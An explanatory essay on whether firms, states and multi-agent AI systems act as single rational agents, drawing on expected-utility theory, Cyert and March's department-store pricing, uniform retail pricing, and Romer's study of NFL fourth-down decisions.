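# Do organizations act as single rational agents? Evidence from firms, states, courts and systems of many AI agents

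## What it would mean for an organization to act as one decision-maker

An organization is a composite agent, a system whose parts each make decisions. Hundreds of people decide a company's prices, hires and investments, and they know different things and answer to different superiors. The same holds for a ministry, a court or an army. People still talk about an organization as if it were a single agent ("the company wants a larger share of the market"), and much theory models it that way. Textbook economics treats the firm as one agent that maximizes profit. Much of the study of international relations makes the unitary actor assumption, which treats a state as one decision-maker with one set of goals.

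Economists, political scientists and legal theorists have used price lists, budgets, minutes and votes to test whether organizations act as single rational agents. AI researchers took up the question later. Some of them expect highly capable AI systems to behave like ideal rational agents, and developers now assign shared tasks to many instances of one model, which are running copies that each have their own instructions and context. Companies and states are capable, have many decision-makers and often face strong competition, so they come close to a natural experiment on whether such a system ends up acting as one agent. The answer depends on what "acting as one" means, and decision theory has a precise candidate definition.

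### Expected utility and coherence

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can all be explained by one set of probabilities and one fixed set of numerical values for outcomes. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts describes such an agent as assigning a value to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each available action, then taking the action with the highest probability-weighted average value.

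A shipping company must decide whether a freighter leaves port ahead of a possible storm. Suppose it gives an on-time arrival a weight of 10, a day's delay a weight of 6 and a damaged ship a weight of minus 50, and puts the chance of the storm at one in ten. Sailing then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and waiting has 6, so the freighter stays in port. If the chance of the storm is one in twenty, sailing has an expected utility of 7 and the freighter leaves. The two options are equal when the chance is one in fifteen, so the decision changes at that point.

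Choices are coherent when they fit together as if they all served one such ranking. The company's choices can be coherent even if nobody there has written down the number 50, as long as its ships leave or stay as if someone had.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s exactly which preferences have this form. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, restates their theorem for lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

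- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities never causes an abrupt reversal.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If all four hold, there is a function u that gives every outcome ω a number, and the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

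Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω).

The numbers have no natural unit or zero point, so doubling every weight in the shipping company's table, or adding 100 to each, would change none of its decisions. Completeness is probably the hardest of the four conditions for organizations to meet. A university whose charter names both teaching and research, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, may have no preference at all between two budgets.

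### Dominated choices

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should meet the conditions. The usual argument is that an agent who breaks them will lose things it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. These choices are dominated, meaning that another available set of choices would have been better by the diner's own standards. Keeping the first slice would have been better regardless of which toppings the diner prefers.

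AI Impacts gives a corporate version, in which a company cycles through three chief executives who value everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its core business. The company can end up paying for looms and then paying to get rid of them, even if none of the three executives is foolish. Levine notes that competition may over time select against agents that behave this way. Economists have since tested this claim on real firms.

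The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems do not show that every non-maximizer must make dominated choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) supports him, explaining that an agent with no ranking between some of its options can avoid the sure loss by never accepting an offer worse than one it has already turned down. No single utility function represents such an agent's preferences.

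The university with two missions could follow that policy for a century without making a dominated choice. A dominated choice therefore counts against the idea that an organization acts as a single maximizer, but the absence of such choices does not establish that it does.

### Why the goods have to come first

The claim that an organization maximizes utility is empty unless there is some restriction on what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts points out that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace applies this to a creature that only twitches, which may have preferences over whole histories. Ordinary decision theory allows this, since most contemporary authors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia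 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, let a consequence include any fact about the situation that matters to the chooser. On that reading, a company that pays $5 for a bolt in Leeds and $9 for the same bolt in Lyon can still be maximizing utility, because it may prefer bolts bought in Lyon.

The claim can be tested once an observer fixes the goods and the prices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) sets out the relevant result, Afriat's theorem. A buyer who chose one basket when another was affordable revealed a preference for the first. Such preferences can form a chain, with each basket preferred to the next. The buyer's record fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if no chain ends with a basket bought when the chain's first basket would have cost strictly less.

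Suppose a hospital buys nursing time and scanner time in blocks. In spring, nursing costs $2,000 a block and scanning costs $1,000, and the hospital buys four blocks of nursing and two of scanning for $10,000. In autumn the prices are reversed, and it buys two blocks of nursing and four of scanning, again for $10,000. In each season it could have bought the other season's basket for $8,000. No stable ranking of baskets explains these choices, and if the hospital had swapped the two baskets, it would have had the same services over the year and saved $4,000.

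Andrews also describes an index of how bad such a failure is. To calculate it, one shrinks the budgets in the comparisons just enough to remove the contradictions, and the index is the fraction of each budget that remains. A consistent record scores 1, and the hospital scores 0.8.

So an observer has to name the goods before looking at the choices. For a company, the goods are money and the projects or products that money buys. For a safety regulator, they are dollars and lives, and for a government in a crisis, they are the courses of action open to its leaders. For a court or a parliament, they are the answers to the questions it votes on, and for a group of AI agents, the goods are given by the task that its operators set. The day of the week, the building and the name of the official who signed do not count as goods unless the organization said beforehand that it cared about them.

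### Three tests

**Equal trade-offs across sub-units.** Psychologists in 2000 asked subjects to judge Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most of the subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky takes over the case and fills in the other needs. Robert has $100,000,000 and a list of options, among them:

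| Option | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 |
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) |

Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and cares nothing for money itself. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two options, his choice is dominated, because he could have bought both of the others for $890,000 less and saved 103 lives instead of one. To avoid wasting lives, Robert must choose as though he had a single price per life, even if he has no such figure in mind. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more.

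If two departments decide instead of Robert, surgery might approve treatments at up to $1,000,000 a life while the kidney unit turns down a machine that would save lives at about $33,000 each. Even if each department always applies its own price, the hospital as a whole loses lives that it could save at no extra cost, and its budget serves no single goal.

A difference in price between departments does not by itself prove incoherence. Programs often can't be funded in part, and Yudkowsky allows that Robert may rightly pass over a superb program that costs more than his whole budget. The hospital may also value lives unequally. If it counts a child as worth five old people, it can coherently pay more to save a child. But it cannot coherently move money from saving eight old people to saving two children in one ward, and from saving one child to saving two old people in another. The first move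 implies that a child is worth at least four old people, and the second implies at most two.

**Consistent answers to connected questions.** Suppose a company's planning office puts the chance that a rival will launch a product this year at 60 percent, while its treasury puts the chance that the rival will not launch at 70 percent. Each figure is defensible alone, but a trader could sell the planning office a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the rival launches, and sell the treasury a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if it does not. The company would then have paid $1.30 for a guaranteed $1. Andrews cites Bruno de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities avoid every guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if they fit a single probability measure. A firm bears a similar loss, even without a trader, when one division hires for a price war and another budgets as if there won't be one.

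Andrews proposes checks of this sort for language models, and advises running them within one fixed role, because it is not clear that a model's forecasts should agree across roles. He reports a 2025 result by Wen that giving a model specialist personas, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. For an organization, the comparison across roles is the interesting one, because its departments share a budget. Some roles ought to disagree, though, so the test applies only to answers on which the organization itself acts. A state that pays both a prosecutor and a public defender, for example, does not contradict itself when the two ask for different verdicts.

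**Action on the stated goal.** Coherent choices can serve any goal. Andrews remarks that a model could satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function. A company whose managers ran every division for their own comfort, and traded other things for it at the same rate in each, would pass the first two tests. Evidence that an organization acts on its stated goal has to come from decisions in which that goal favors one option and the private interest of the people deciding favors another. The organization also has to state the goal in measurable terms, such as profit or lives saved, because almost any conduct is compatible with "serving the community".

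### Where disunity comes from

Two identical freighters from the same company are in neighboring ports with the same storm ahead, but one leaves and the other stays. This can happen in four broad ways, which call for different remedies.

The managers may have *conflicting goals*, for example if the first port's manager earns a bonus for punctual departures and bears none of the cost of a damaged ship. The cause may be *divided information*, if both managers want what the company wants but only one received the latest forecast. It may be *limited attention*, if both received the forecast but one had forty ships to clear that morning and never opened it. The last cause is *the rule that combines the parts' views*, which can operate even when everyone is well informed and well meaning. Majority voting can produce circular or contradictory decisions even when each member's views are consistent,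 and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions.

Real cases mix these causes, and an organization may have trouble correcting any of them. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss makes an entity more coherent only if the entity can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to be a priority, the loss prompts it to change, and it can alter its own preferences. A person who notices they are paying twice for the same thing can usually stop. In the shipping company, perhaps nobody sees both ports' records, or whoever does lacks the authority to change the bonus.

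Disunity is different from ignorance. If every office of the company puts the chance of the storm at one in twenty, and both ships leave and come back damaged, the company was wrong but united. Divided information is a borderline case, because the company had the forecast in the sense that an employee did. To classify it, we can ask whether one set of probabilities could account for both managers' decisions. With identical ships and weights, none could, so the case counts as disunity, even though each manager acted sensibly on what he knew.

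Departing from the ideal is not always a failure. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, and Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms. They conclude that maximizing is not always worth the resources it takes.

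A shipping company that keeps every vessel in port above a certain wind speed will sometimes hold back a ship that should have sailed. But the rule saves its dispatchers a calculation for every departure, and it may well be the best policy once the company counts their time. An observer could defend any decision this way by supposing that a better one would have taken too much effort, just as some utility function can be found to fit any behavior. The defense therefore has force only where the effort of deciding is at least roughly known. A gap of a few dollars between two departments is no evidence of disunity if closing it takes a week of meetings, but the effort of deciding is a hard way to explain a gap worth millions that persists for years when one phone call would close it.

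## How a department store and modern retail chains set prices

Prices are a good place to look for a single decision-maker inside a company because they directly affect profit and leave a record. In the 1950s, the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March began studying how companies decide, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They doubted the textbook assumptions that firms maximize profit and know everything they would need to do so. They studied a large American department store, among other firms, and their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes how the buyer in one department, the employee who ordered and priced its goods, arrived at each price.

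### The buyer's rules

For new goods, the department aimed at a markup of 40 percent of the selling price. The buyer divided the invoice cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 came to $10 and was priced at $9.95. If no competitor carried the item, the buyer chose the next higher price on the department's schedule.

For planned sales, a table gave the sale price for each common regular price. The price of other goods had to fall by at least 15 percent if it was normally $3 or less, and by at least a sixth if it was higher. A sale price had to end in 0 or 5 and couldn't match a regular price for that kind of goods. The $9.95 item could therefore cost at most $8.25 in a sale.

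When goods did not sell, the buyer marked them down. The general rule for a first markdown was to cut the price by a third and then lower it to the next price ending in 85 cents, so a $9.95 item would drop to $5.85.

Cyert and March wrote these rules into a computer program and compared its predictions with random samples of the department's actual prices. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched to the penny. The program got 188 of 197 regular prices right, 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdown prices.

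This is strong evidence that the buyer followed rules, at least in one department of one store. It is weaker evidence against profit maximization, because a good rule can lead to the most profitable price. Economists measure customers' sensitivity with the price elasticity of demand, written here as ε: if the price goes up by 1 percent, the number of units sold falls by about ε percent. When ε is constant and greater than 1, the most profitable price for an item with unit cost c is

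P = c × ε / (ε − 1).

Dividing the cost by 0.6 gives this price when ε is 2.5. The buyer's rule was therefore ideal for a department in which every item had an elasticity of 2.5, but wrong for goods whose customers were much more or less sensitive to price. The exception for exclusive goods moved prices in the right direction, since customers who can't find an item elsewhere are less sensitive to its price.

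The markdown rule can also be defended as a good approximation to the best policy. Lazear (1984), in *Retail Pricing and Clearance Sales*, models a seller who doesn't know what customers will pay but can learn from failing to sell. The seller should start with a high price and cut it if the item doesn't sell. Suppose a store has one dress, and as far as it knows every customer would pay the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $90. With one chance to sell, the best price is $45, which brings in $22.50 on average. With two chances, the store should ask $60 and then, if the dress is still there, $30, which raises average revenue to $30. Cutting the $60 price by only a third, as the department did, would bring in about $28.90. The rule therefore earns about 4 percent less than the best policy, but the department's buyer doesn't have to calculate the best markdown.

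### Four ideas about how firms decide

Cyert and March drew a broader theory from studies like this one. They saw the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things from it and never fully agree.

The firm copes with conflicting goals through what Cyert and March called *quasi-resolution of conflict*. Its members set a separate minimum level for each goal, and different people look after each one, without settling which goal matters most. The department had a sales goal and a markup goal. Expected sales governed how much the buyer ordered and the markup goal governed prices, with little connection between the two decisions. In a textbook, a store chooses price and quantity together, because the number of units it can sell depends on the price.

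*Uncertainty avoidance* is the habit of working in ways that require few forecasts. The buyer placed cautious advance orders, watched early sales and reordered by a standard formula, rather than estimating probabilities for next season's demand. Conventional markups also reduced the need for forecasts, because a store can largely predict its rivals' prices when they all apply the same markup to the same wholesale costs.

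The remaining two ideas describe how firms change. In *problemistic search*, people in a firm look for new options when they are missing a goal. They start close to the symptom and to what they already do, and stop once the goal is within reach again. A department whose sales fell behind would try more promotion, or press its suppliers for cheaper goods that it could sell at a low price, rather than work out from scratch whether 40 percent was the right markup. In *organizational learning*, a firm adjusts its goals with experience. It tends to raise a target it beats and lower one it keeps missing. It also keeps the rules that have worked.

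Of the causes of disunity in the previous section, conflicting goals and limited attention matter most here. The theory also explains why neither has to cause an open fight. In a good year, a firm has slack, meaning resources it could use for its stated goal but does not, and it can use this slack to satisfy people whose demands would otherwise conflict.

### Meeting goals one at a time

Cyert and March took their main departure from maximization from Herbert Simon, their colleague at Carnegie. Simon described people as *satisficing*, meaning that they set a level that counts as good enough and take the first option that reaches it. In one of his examples, a person selling a house settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. If offers keep falling short, the seller lowers that price.

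Satisficing requires much less of the chooser than maximizing expected utility does. The seller doesn't need probabilities for future offers or a view on whether a very good offer is worth twice as much as a good one. The difference is greatest when there are several goals. A seller who wants at least $400,000 and a sale before June can check each offer against both conditions without deciding how many dollars a month's delay is worth. But the outcome depends on the order in which offers arrive, so two sellers with identical conditions can get very different deals. A seller who accepts $400,000 on Monday may miss an offer of $450,000 on Tuesday.

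A firm can also attend to its goals in turn. Cyert and March called this *sequential attention to goals*, and it lets a firm pursue conflicting goals without ranking them. Suppose the department's sales are behind target in March. It runs promotions that add $10,000 of sales but reduce gross margin (sales minus what it paid for the goods) by $3,000. By June sales are fine but margin is behind, so it drops some low-priced lines, which cuts sales by $10,000 and raises margin by $1,000. Together, the two changes leave sales unchanged and the department $2,000 worse off.

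Each decision solved that month's problem, but judged by the department's own two goals, sales and margin, the two together were worse than doing nothing in either month. In March the department gave up 30 cents of margin for each extra dollar of sales, and in June it gave up a dollar of sales for each extra 10 cents of margin. No fixed weighting of sales against margin explains both decisions, unless something else had changed in between. Nobody in the department would notice a contradiction, because nobody had to compare March with June.

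Cyert and March described a firm whose goals stay unranked, and they doubted that it maximizes anything. William Baumol, another economist who rejected profit maximization at about this time, proposed that large firms maximize sales revenue as long as profit stays above some minimum. Baumol's firm also has two goals, but it always ranks any two plans the same way, so it would not have made both the March and the June decisions in unchanged conditions.

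### One price for thousands of stores

Cyert and March didn't estimate demand at the department store, so their study doesn't show how much money such rules lose. Economists could later estimate demand with data from supermarket checkout scanners, which record the price and quantity of everything a store sells. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) uses such records from 73 chains, which together have more than 22,000 food stores, drugstores and mass-merchandise stores.

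DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores. Some chains divide the country into pricing zones, but prices differ little between them. Customers differ much more from store to store. In the average chain, income per person is about $23,000 around a store near the bottom of the range and about $41,000 around one near the top. Some stores also have many competitors nearby, while others have few. Elasticities estimated from the sales records differ substantially between stores of the same chain.

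A chain may lose little profit by charging the same price everywhere. Suppose it pays $1 for a jar of sauce and sells it in two towns. By the pricing formula, the best price is $2.00 in a rich town, where the elasticity is 2, and $1.50 in a poorer town, where it is 3. Suppose also that each store would earn $100 a week on the sauce at its own best price. The best single price is about $1.67, at which the two stores together earn about $193 instead of $200. That price is 33 cents too low in the rich town and 17 cents too high in the poorer one, but the chain loses only about 3.4 percent of the profit on the sauce, because profit changes slowly near its peak.

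DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain loses $16 million a year by not charging optimal prices. Della Vigna and Gentzkow (2017), a draft from two years earlier, put the average chain's loss at 7 percent of profits, and *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains*, NBER's summary of that work for general readers, puts it at 7 to 9 percent. These figures depend on the demand model. If customers respond to prices over months in ways that weekly sales records don't capture, the best local prices could be closer together than the estimates imply, and the loss smaller.

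Simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The study found that average prices differ *between* chains broadly as the model predicts, with higher prices at chains whose customers are less sensitive to price. Somebody in each chain seems to understand its customers well enough to choose a sensible general price level. The chain then applies that level in places where it doesn't fit, much as a company might apply one hurdle rate, the minimum return it requires to approve an investment, to projects with very different risks.

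Most chains therefore fail the test of equal trade-offs across sub-units. A chain could raise the price of sauce in the rich town, lower it in the poorer one and earn more in both, with the same goods and customers. Whether this counts against the chain as a single agent depends on why it doesn't make these changes.

### Why a chain might charge one price

Setting thousands of prices separately for hundreds of stores takes people, software and experiments. Simon argued in 1962 that price setting requires so much information and calculation that firms can use only simple rules of thumb. In their 2017 draft, DellaVigna and Gentzkow considered advertising, tacit collusion, fairness and the fixed costs of managing prices as explanations for uniform pricing, and found most support for fixed costs. If flexible prices would cost a chain more than $16 million a year to run, uniform prices are the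 best policy for a firm that acts as a single rational agent.

Later work gives this explanation mixed support. Günter Hitsch, Ali Hortaçsu and Xiliang Lin argue in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets* (2021) that it is hard to tell one store's demand from another's in the sales data that retailers have. A chain that acted on its noisy estimates could easily raise prices in the wrong towns, so a careful maximizer might hold back. But Andrew Butters, Daniel Sacks and Boyoung Seo found in *How Do National Firms Respond to Local Cost Shocks?* (2022) that chains change prices locally when a local cost, such as an excise tax, changes. So the chains can charge different prices in different places when they see a reason to. They seem to find it expensive or unfamiliar to respond to differences in demand, which they have to estimate.

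Customers may also resent paying more than people in the next town, and a chain that advertises nationally has a reputation to protect. The published version of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's study gives more space to this concern and to managerial inertia because people in the industry often mentioned both. A united firm would take customers' resentment into account. In that case the $16 million is an overestimate, because the benchmark considers only how each store's customers react to that store's prices. Resentment is a more convincing explanation for stores close enough together for shoppers to compare, or for chains that post prices online, than for a can of soup sold in two states a thousand miles apart. Uniform prices are also not especially fair, because they raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones.

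A third possibility is that head office doesn't trust its store managers. A manager whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to cut prices too far, and one who dislikes complaints might never raise prices. Setting prices centrally prevents this but ignores what managers know about their customers. That could be a sensible policy, but the reason for it would be that the company isn't united. If all its managers shared its goal, it could let them set prices. Central control also doesn't require uniform prices, since head office has every store's sales records and could set a different price for each store without asking the managers.

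Uniform pricing can also raise a chain's profits by softening competition. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of digital cameras, based on 11 million store-level sales observations in 1,600 local markets. Two of the retailers in the study set national prices and a third set local ones. The researchers concluded that a national price can be more profitable, depending on the competition a chain faces. A chain that sets local prices will be tempted to undercut a nearby rival, and the rival will cut its prices in response. A chain committed to one national price can't easily do this, so its rivals have less reason to fear a price war and may keep their prices higher.

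Cost-based rules like the department store's might work in the same way. Armstrong and Huck, in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, discuss how owners can gain by employing managers who don't aim at profit, including managers who base prices on sunk costs (money already spent that can't be recovered). Such managers charge more than a profit maximizer would, and if rivals raise their prices in response, everyone's profits can rise. This inflexibility is rational for a united firm, provided that its rivals know about it and believe it will last. This explanation fits cameras better than groceries, where DellaVigna and Gentzkow found less support for tacit collusion than for the costs of management as an explanation.

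Decision costs, customers' resentment and softer competition would all make uniform prices sensible for a united firm, but distrust of managers and inertia would not. The evidence doesn't clearly separate these explanations, and the answer probably varies between chains, though inertia deserves more weight than people who think firms maximize profit would give it. With $16 million a year at stake, a chain that suspected a gain could test local prices in a few dozen stores for much less, and would learn something even if the estimates were wrong.

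Cyert and March's account of search suggests why a chain may never try anything but uniform prices. Managers look for new options when they miss a target, but a chain bases next year's budget on this year's results, which uniform prices have already lowered. The lost profit therefore doesn't show up as a missed target. If inertia is the main cause, chains should reconsider their prices after bad years, whatever their technology. If decision costs are the main cause, they should reconsider as data and software get cheaper, in good years and bad.

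## Whether competition makes firms maximize: football teams, power generators and textile mills

A supermarket chain that charges the wrong price in half its towns should lose profit to a chain that prices better. Economists have long used this argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit, even while granting that managers follow rules of thumb like those in Cyert and March's department store. If they are right, competition could make a company whose members disagree behave like a single maximizer without anyone intending it.

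### The selection argument

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition selects firms by their profits, and Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. Firms set prices and run their plants in many ways, some by calculation and some by habit or guesswork. Those that make more money survive and grow, while the others shrink or close. On this argument, the surviving firms eventually act as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers believe they are doing. Friedman compared this to natural selection. Alchian claimed somewhat less, since a firm needs only some profit to survive, which may be less than the most it could have made.

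In the 1960s, Sidney Winter objected that the argument depends on conditions that often fail. Some firms must already use the better method, because competition can only spread methods that somebody has tried. Those firms must also grow by taking business from the rest, and be able to pass their methods on to their own new plants or to imitators.

Suppose a tenth of a city's bread comes from bakeries with a better way of planning production. If their output grows by 20 percent a year relative to the other bakeries' output, they will bake half the city's bread after about 12 years. At 5 percent a year, this will take about 45 years, and by then ovens and tastes will have changed. The better bakeries will never take over if their owners spend the profits on houses instead of ovens, or if only one baker knows the method and he retires.

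### A fourth down on the 2-yard line

Outsiders rarely know enough about a large company's costs and alternatives to check whether it maximizes profit. David Romer, an economist at Berkeley, found a simpler case in American football. His paper *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) studies one decision that National Football League (NFL) coaches face several times in every game.

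A football team with the ball has four plays, or downs, to move it 10 yards toward the opponent's goal line. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If it fails, the opponent takes over where the last play ended. On fourth down a team can punt, which gives the opponent the ball but much farther back. If it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between two posts that scores three points. It can also "go for it" by running an ordinary play to gain the remaining yards. Carrying the ball over the goal line is a touchdown, which scores six points and almost always leads to a seventh.

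The selection argument should work well for football teams. Strategy on the field affects a team's profits almost entirely through its chance of winning, so nobody has to guess at costs. Coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year. Teams face the same decision every week and can watch what all the others do.

Romer began by estimating the value of having the ball at each point on the field. The value V of a situation is the number of points by which an average team can expect to outscore an average opponent from then on. It satisfies

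V(now) = expected value of [net points scored before the next situation ± V(next)],

with a plus sign if the same team has the ball in the next situation and a minus sign if the other team has it. He estimated these values from the first quarters of 732 games played from 1998 to 2000, because in the first quarter a team can ignore the clock and the score. A first down on a team's own 1-yard line, right in front of the goal it defends, is worth minus 1.6 points. The value reaches zero around the 15-yard line and then rises by a point roughly every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff, which the opponent does after every touchdown or field goal, is worth 0.6 points.

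Now suppose that a team has a fourth down 2 yards from the opponent's goal line early in the game. A field goal is virtually certain, and it is worth 3 points minus the 0.6 that the opponent gains from the kickoff, or 2.4. A touchdown is worth about 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 points. If the team tries for a touchdown and fails, the opponent has the ball on its own 2-yard line, which is such a bad position that the failure is still worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Teams score a touchdown from there about 45 percent of the time, so the choices compare as follows:

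- Going for it: 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points
- Kicking: 2.4 points

Each extra point early in a game raises the chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points, so going for it raises that chance by about 3 percentage points. Going for it would be the better choice even if it succeeded only 18 percent of the time. Teams in the sample faced this decision nine times and kicked a field goal every time.

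Romer worked out two other clear cases in the same way:

| Fourth-down situation | Success rate needed | Actual success rate | Gain in chance of winning | Teams' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yards from the goal line | 18% | 45% | about 3 points | always kicked |
| 1 yard from the goal line | 16% | 62% | about 5 points | kicked about half the time |
| 1 yard to gain, 35 to 40 yards from the goal line | 39% | 64% | about 2.5 points | kicked about half the time |

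Over the whole field, going for it was better on average in 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs, but teams kicked in 959 of them, or 90 percent. They went for it in only 9 of the 1,604 cases where kicking was better, so nearly all the errors were kicks. Romer estimated that these errors reduced a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points per game, or slightly more than one win every three seasons. A later estimate by Yam and Lopez, cited in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023), is similar, at about 0.4 wins a year.

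### Whether the coaches had good reasons

Coaches might simply dislike risk, but in this case that is no excuse. A game ends in a win or a loss (ties are rare), so a choice that wins with probability p has an expected utility of

p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss).

This rises with p for anyone who would rather win, however much they hate losing. A coach could reasonably be cautious about points if the first few mattered most, but Romer found no sign that they did. Three extra points early in a game raise the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raise it by 16.2, so a touchdown is worth slightly more than seven-thirds of a field goal. Teams were also too cautious when they were behind late in the game and should have gambled.

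On the 512 fourth downs in a team's own half where going for it was better on average, teams went for it 7 times. Coaches also know things that the averages leave out, such as the weather and the state of their own kicker. But if that knowledge justified their choices, nearly all of these fourth downs must have been bad moments to go for it and the few exceptions superb ones. Their attempts would then have succeeded far more often than ordinary plays. Romer compared the results of 1,338 actual attempts with those he expected from third-down plays, and they were almost identical.

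More recent statistical work gives coaches a better defense. Play-by-play records round the distance a team needs to whole yards, so a play with 2 inches to go and one with 71 inches to go both count as "fourth and 1". Coaches tend to go for it when the true distance is short, so success rates from those attempts overstate the chances on longer ones. Sandholtz and colleagues cite two studies, by Lopez and by Daly-Grafstein, which found that this selection makes the models' advice too aggressive. In *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), Brill, Yurko and Wyner examined the models that analysts now use, which estimate the chance of winning directly. These draw on hundreds of thousands of plays from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. Brill and his co-authors refitted their model many times on resampled games and found that far fewer decisions were clear-cut than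 analysts claim.

So some of Romer's 959 kicks were probably close calls, and a few may have been right. The choice was much clearer at the 2-yard line, where touchdown attempts succeeded at more than twice the rate needed to justify them.

Sandholtz and colleagues also tried to find an attitude to risk that would explain coaches' choices from 2014 to 2022. They assumed that a coach judges each option by its result in a fairly bad case rather than its average result, and estimated how bad a case best fit the coaches' decisions. The coaches looked cautious, as expected, but more so in their own half of the field than in the opponent's, so a single fixed attitude to risk fits their behavior poorly.

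### How long the correction took

Romer proposed two explanations and a way to tell them apart. Coaches, owners or fans might dislike seeing a team's chances fall after a failed gamble, even if the gamble was a good one. To justify punting with 1 yard to gain at the opponent's 35 to 40, though, a decision-maker would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise. Or coaches might have wanted to win but relied on experience that misled them. Romer expected behavior to stay the same if the cause was a dislike of failed gambles. If the cause was error, he expected better data, more computing power and published analysis to gradually correct it.

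Carter and Machol argued as early as 1978 that teams kicked too often, but the leaguewide jump in going for it on fourth down came in 2018, according to FTN Fantasy, which rates coaches on their aggressiveness. Teams went for it on fourth-and-1 less than half of the time in 2017 and 69 percent of the time early in the 2020 season, according to ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020).

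Even then the correction was incomplete. In the first nine weeks of the 2021 season, teams faced 268 fourth downs on which the league's own model favored going for it by at least two percentage points of winning probability. They went for it on 55 percent of these (147), the highest rate in the six years that the *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021) covers. Teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. Little of that rise comes from the season being one game longer. On fourth-and-1 in the opponent's half, teams went for it 88 percent of the time in 2024, up from 70 percent in 2014, according to Fox Sports.

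Better decisions explain only part of the change in kicking. Punts fell to 3.5 per team per game in 2025, the lowest in NFL history, but NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low* also credits new kickoff rules and kickers who can score from farther away. Some coaches have also become too aggressive. FTN Fantasy notes that Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions sometimes goes for it when the models favor a kick.

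By Romer's test, the evidence points to error. The test is imperfect, though, because a coach's private reasons can also change. Analysts now judge fourth-down decisions online, so a coach who punts from the wrong place can expect criticism he would have escaped in 2000. Some coaches may have learned only that they will now be blamed for such punts.

Either way, competition was slow to correct teams' decisions, and Winter's conditions explain why. For decades no team used the better method consistently, so no team could see it work for a rival. A winning team cannot expand, because every team plays the same number of games, and a losing team keeps its place in the league. Bad decisions could only disappear if owners replaced coaches or coaches copied one another. But owners judge coaches largely by wins, and luck alone typically moves an average team's 16-game record by about two wins in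 either direction. The gain from the better fourth-down policy, a third of a win per season, is hard to see against that. Two otherwise equal teams would have to play for well over a hundred seasons before the difference showed up clearly in the standings.

### Selling electricity in Texas

One good decision in football has a small, indirect effect on profit, but in the Texas electricity market a company that made a poor offer lost money within the hour. Generating companies sent the grid operator a schedule for each hour showing how much power they would supply at each price, and the operator set a price at which supply met demand. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared these schedules with the ones that would have earned the most. They had detailed data on each company's costs, which economists usually lack. Without such data, an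 observer can explain any strange offer by assuming a strange cost, just as some utility function will fit any behavior.

The most profitable schedule depends on how far a company's own sales move the price. Suppose that each additional megawatt-hour costs a company c dollars to produce and lowers the market price by b dollars. When the company sells one more, it earns the price p but loses b on each of the q megawatt-hours that it is already selling at the market price. It should therefore stop at the point where

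p − c = b × q.

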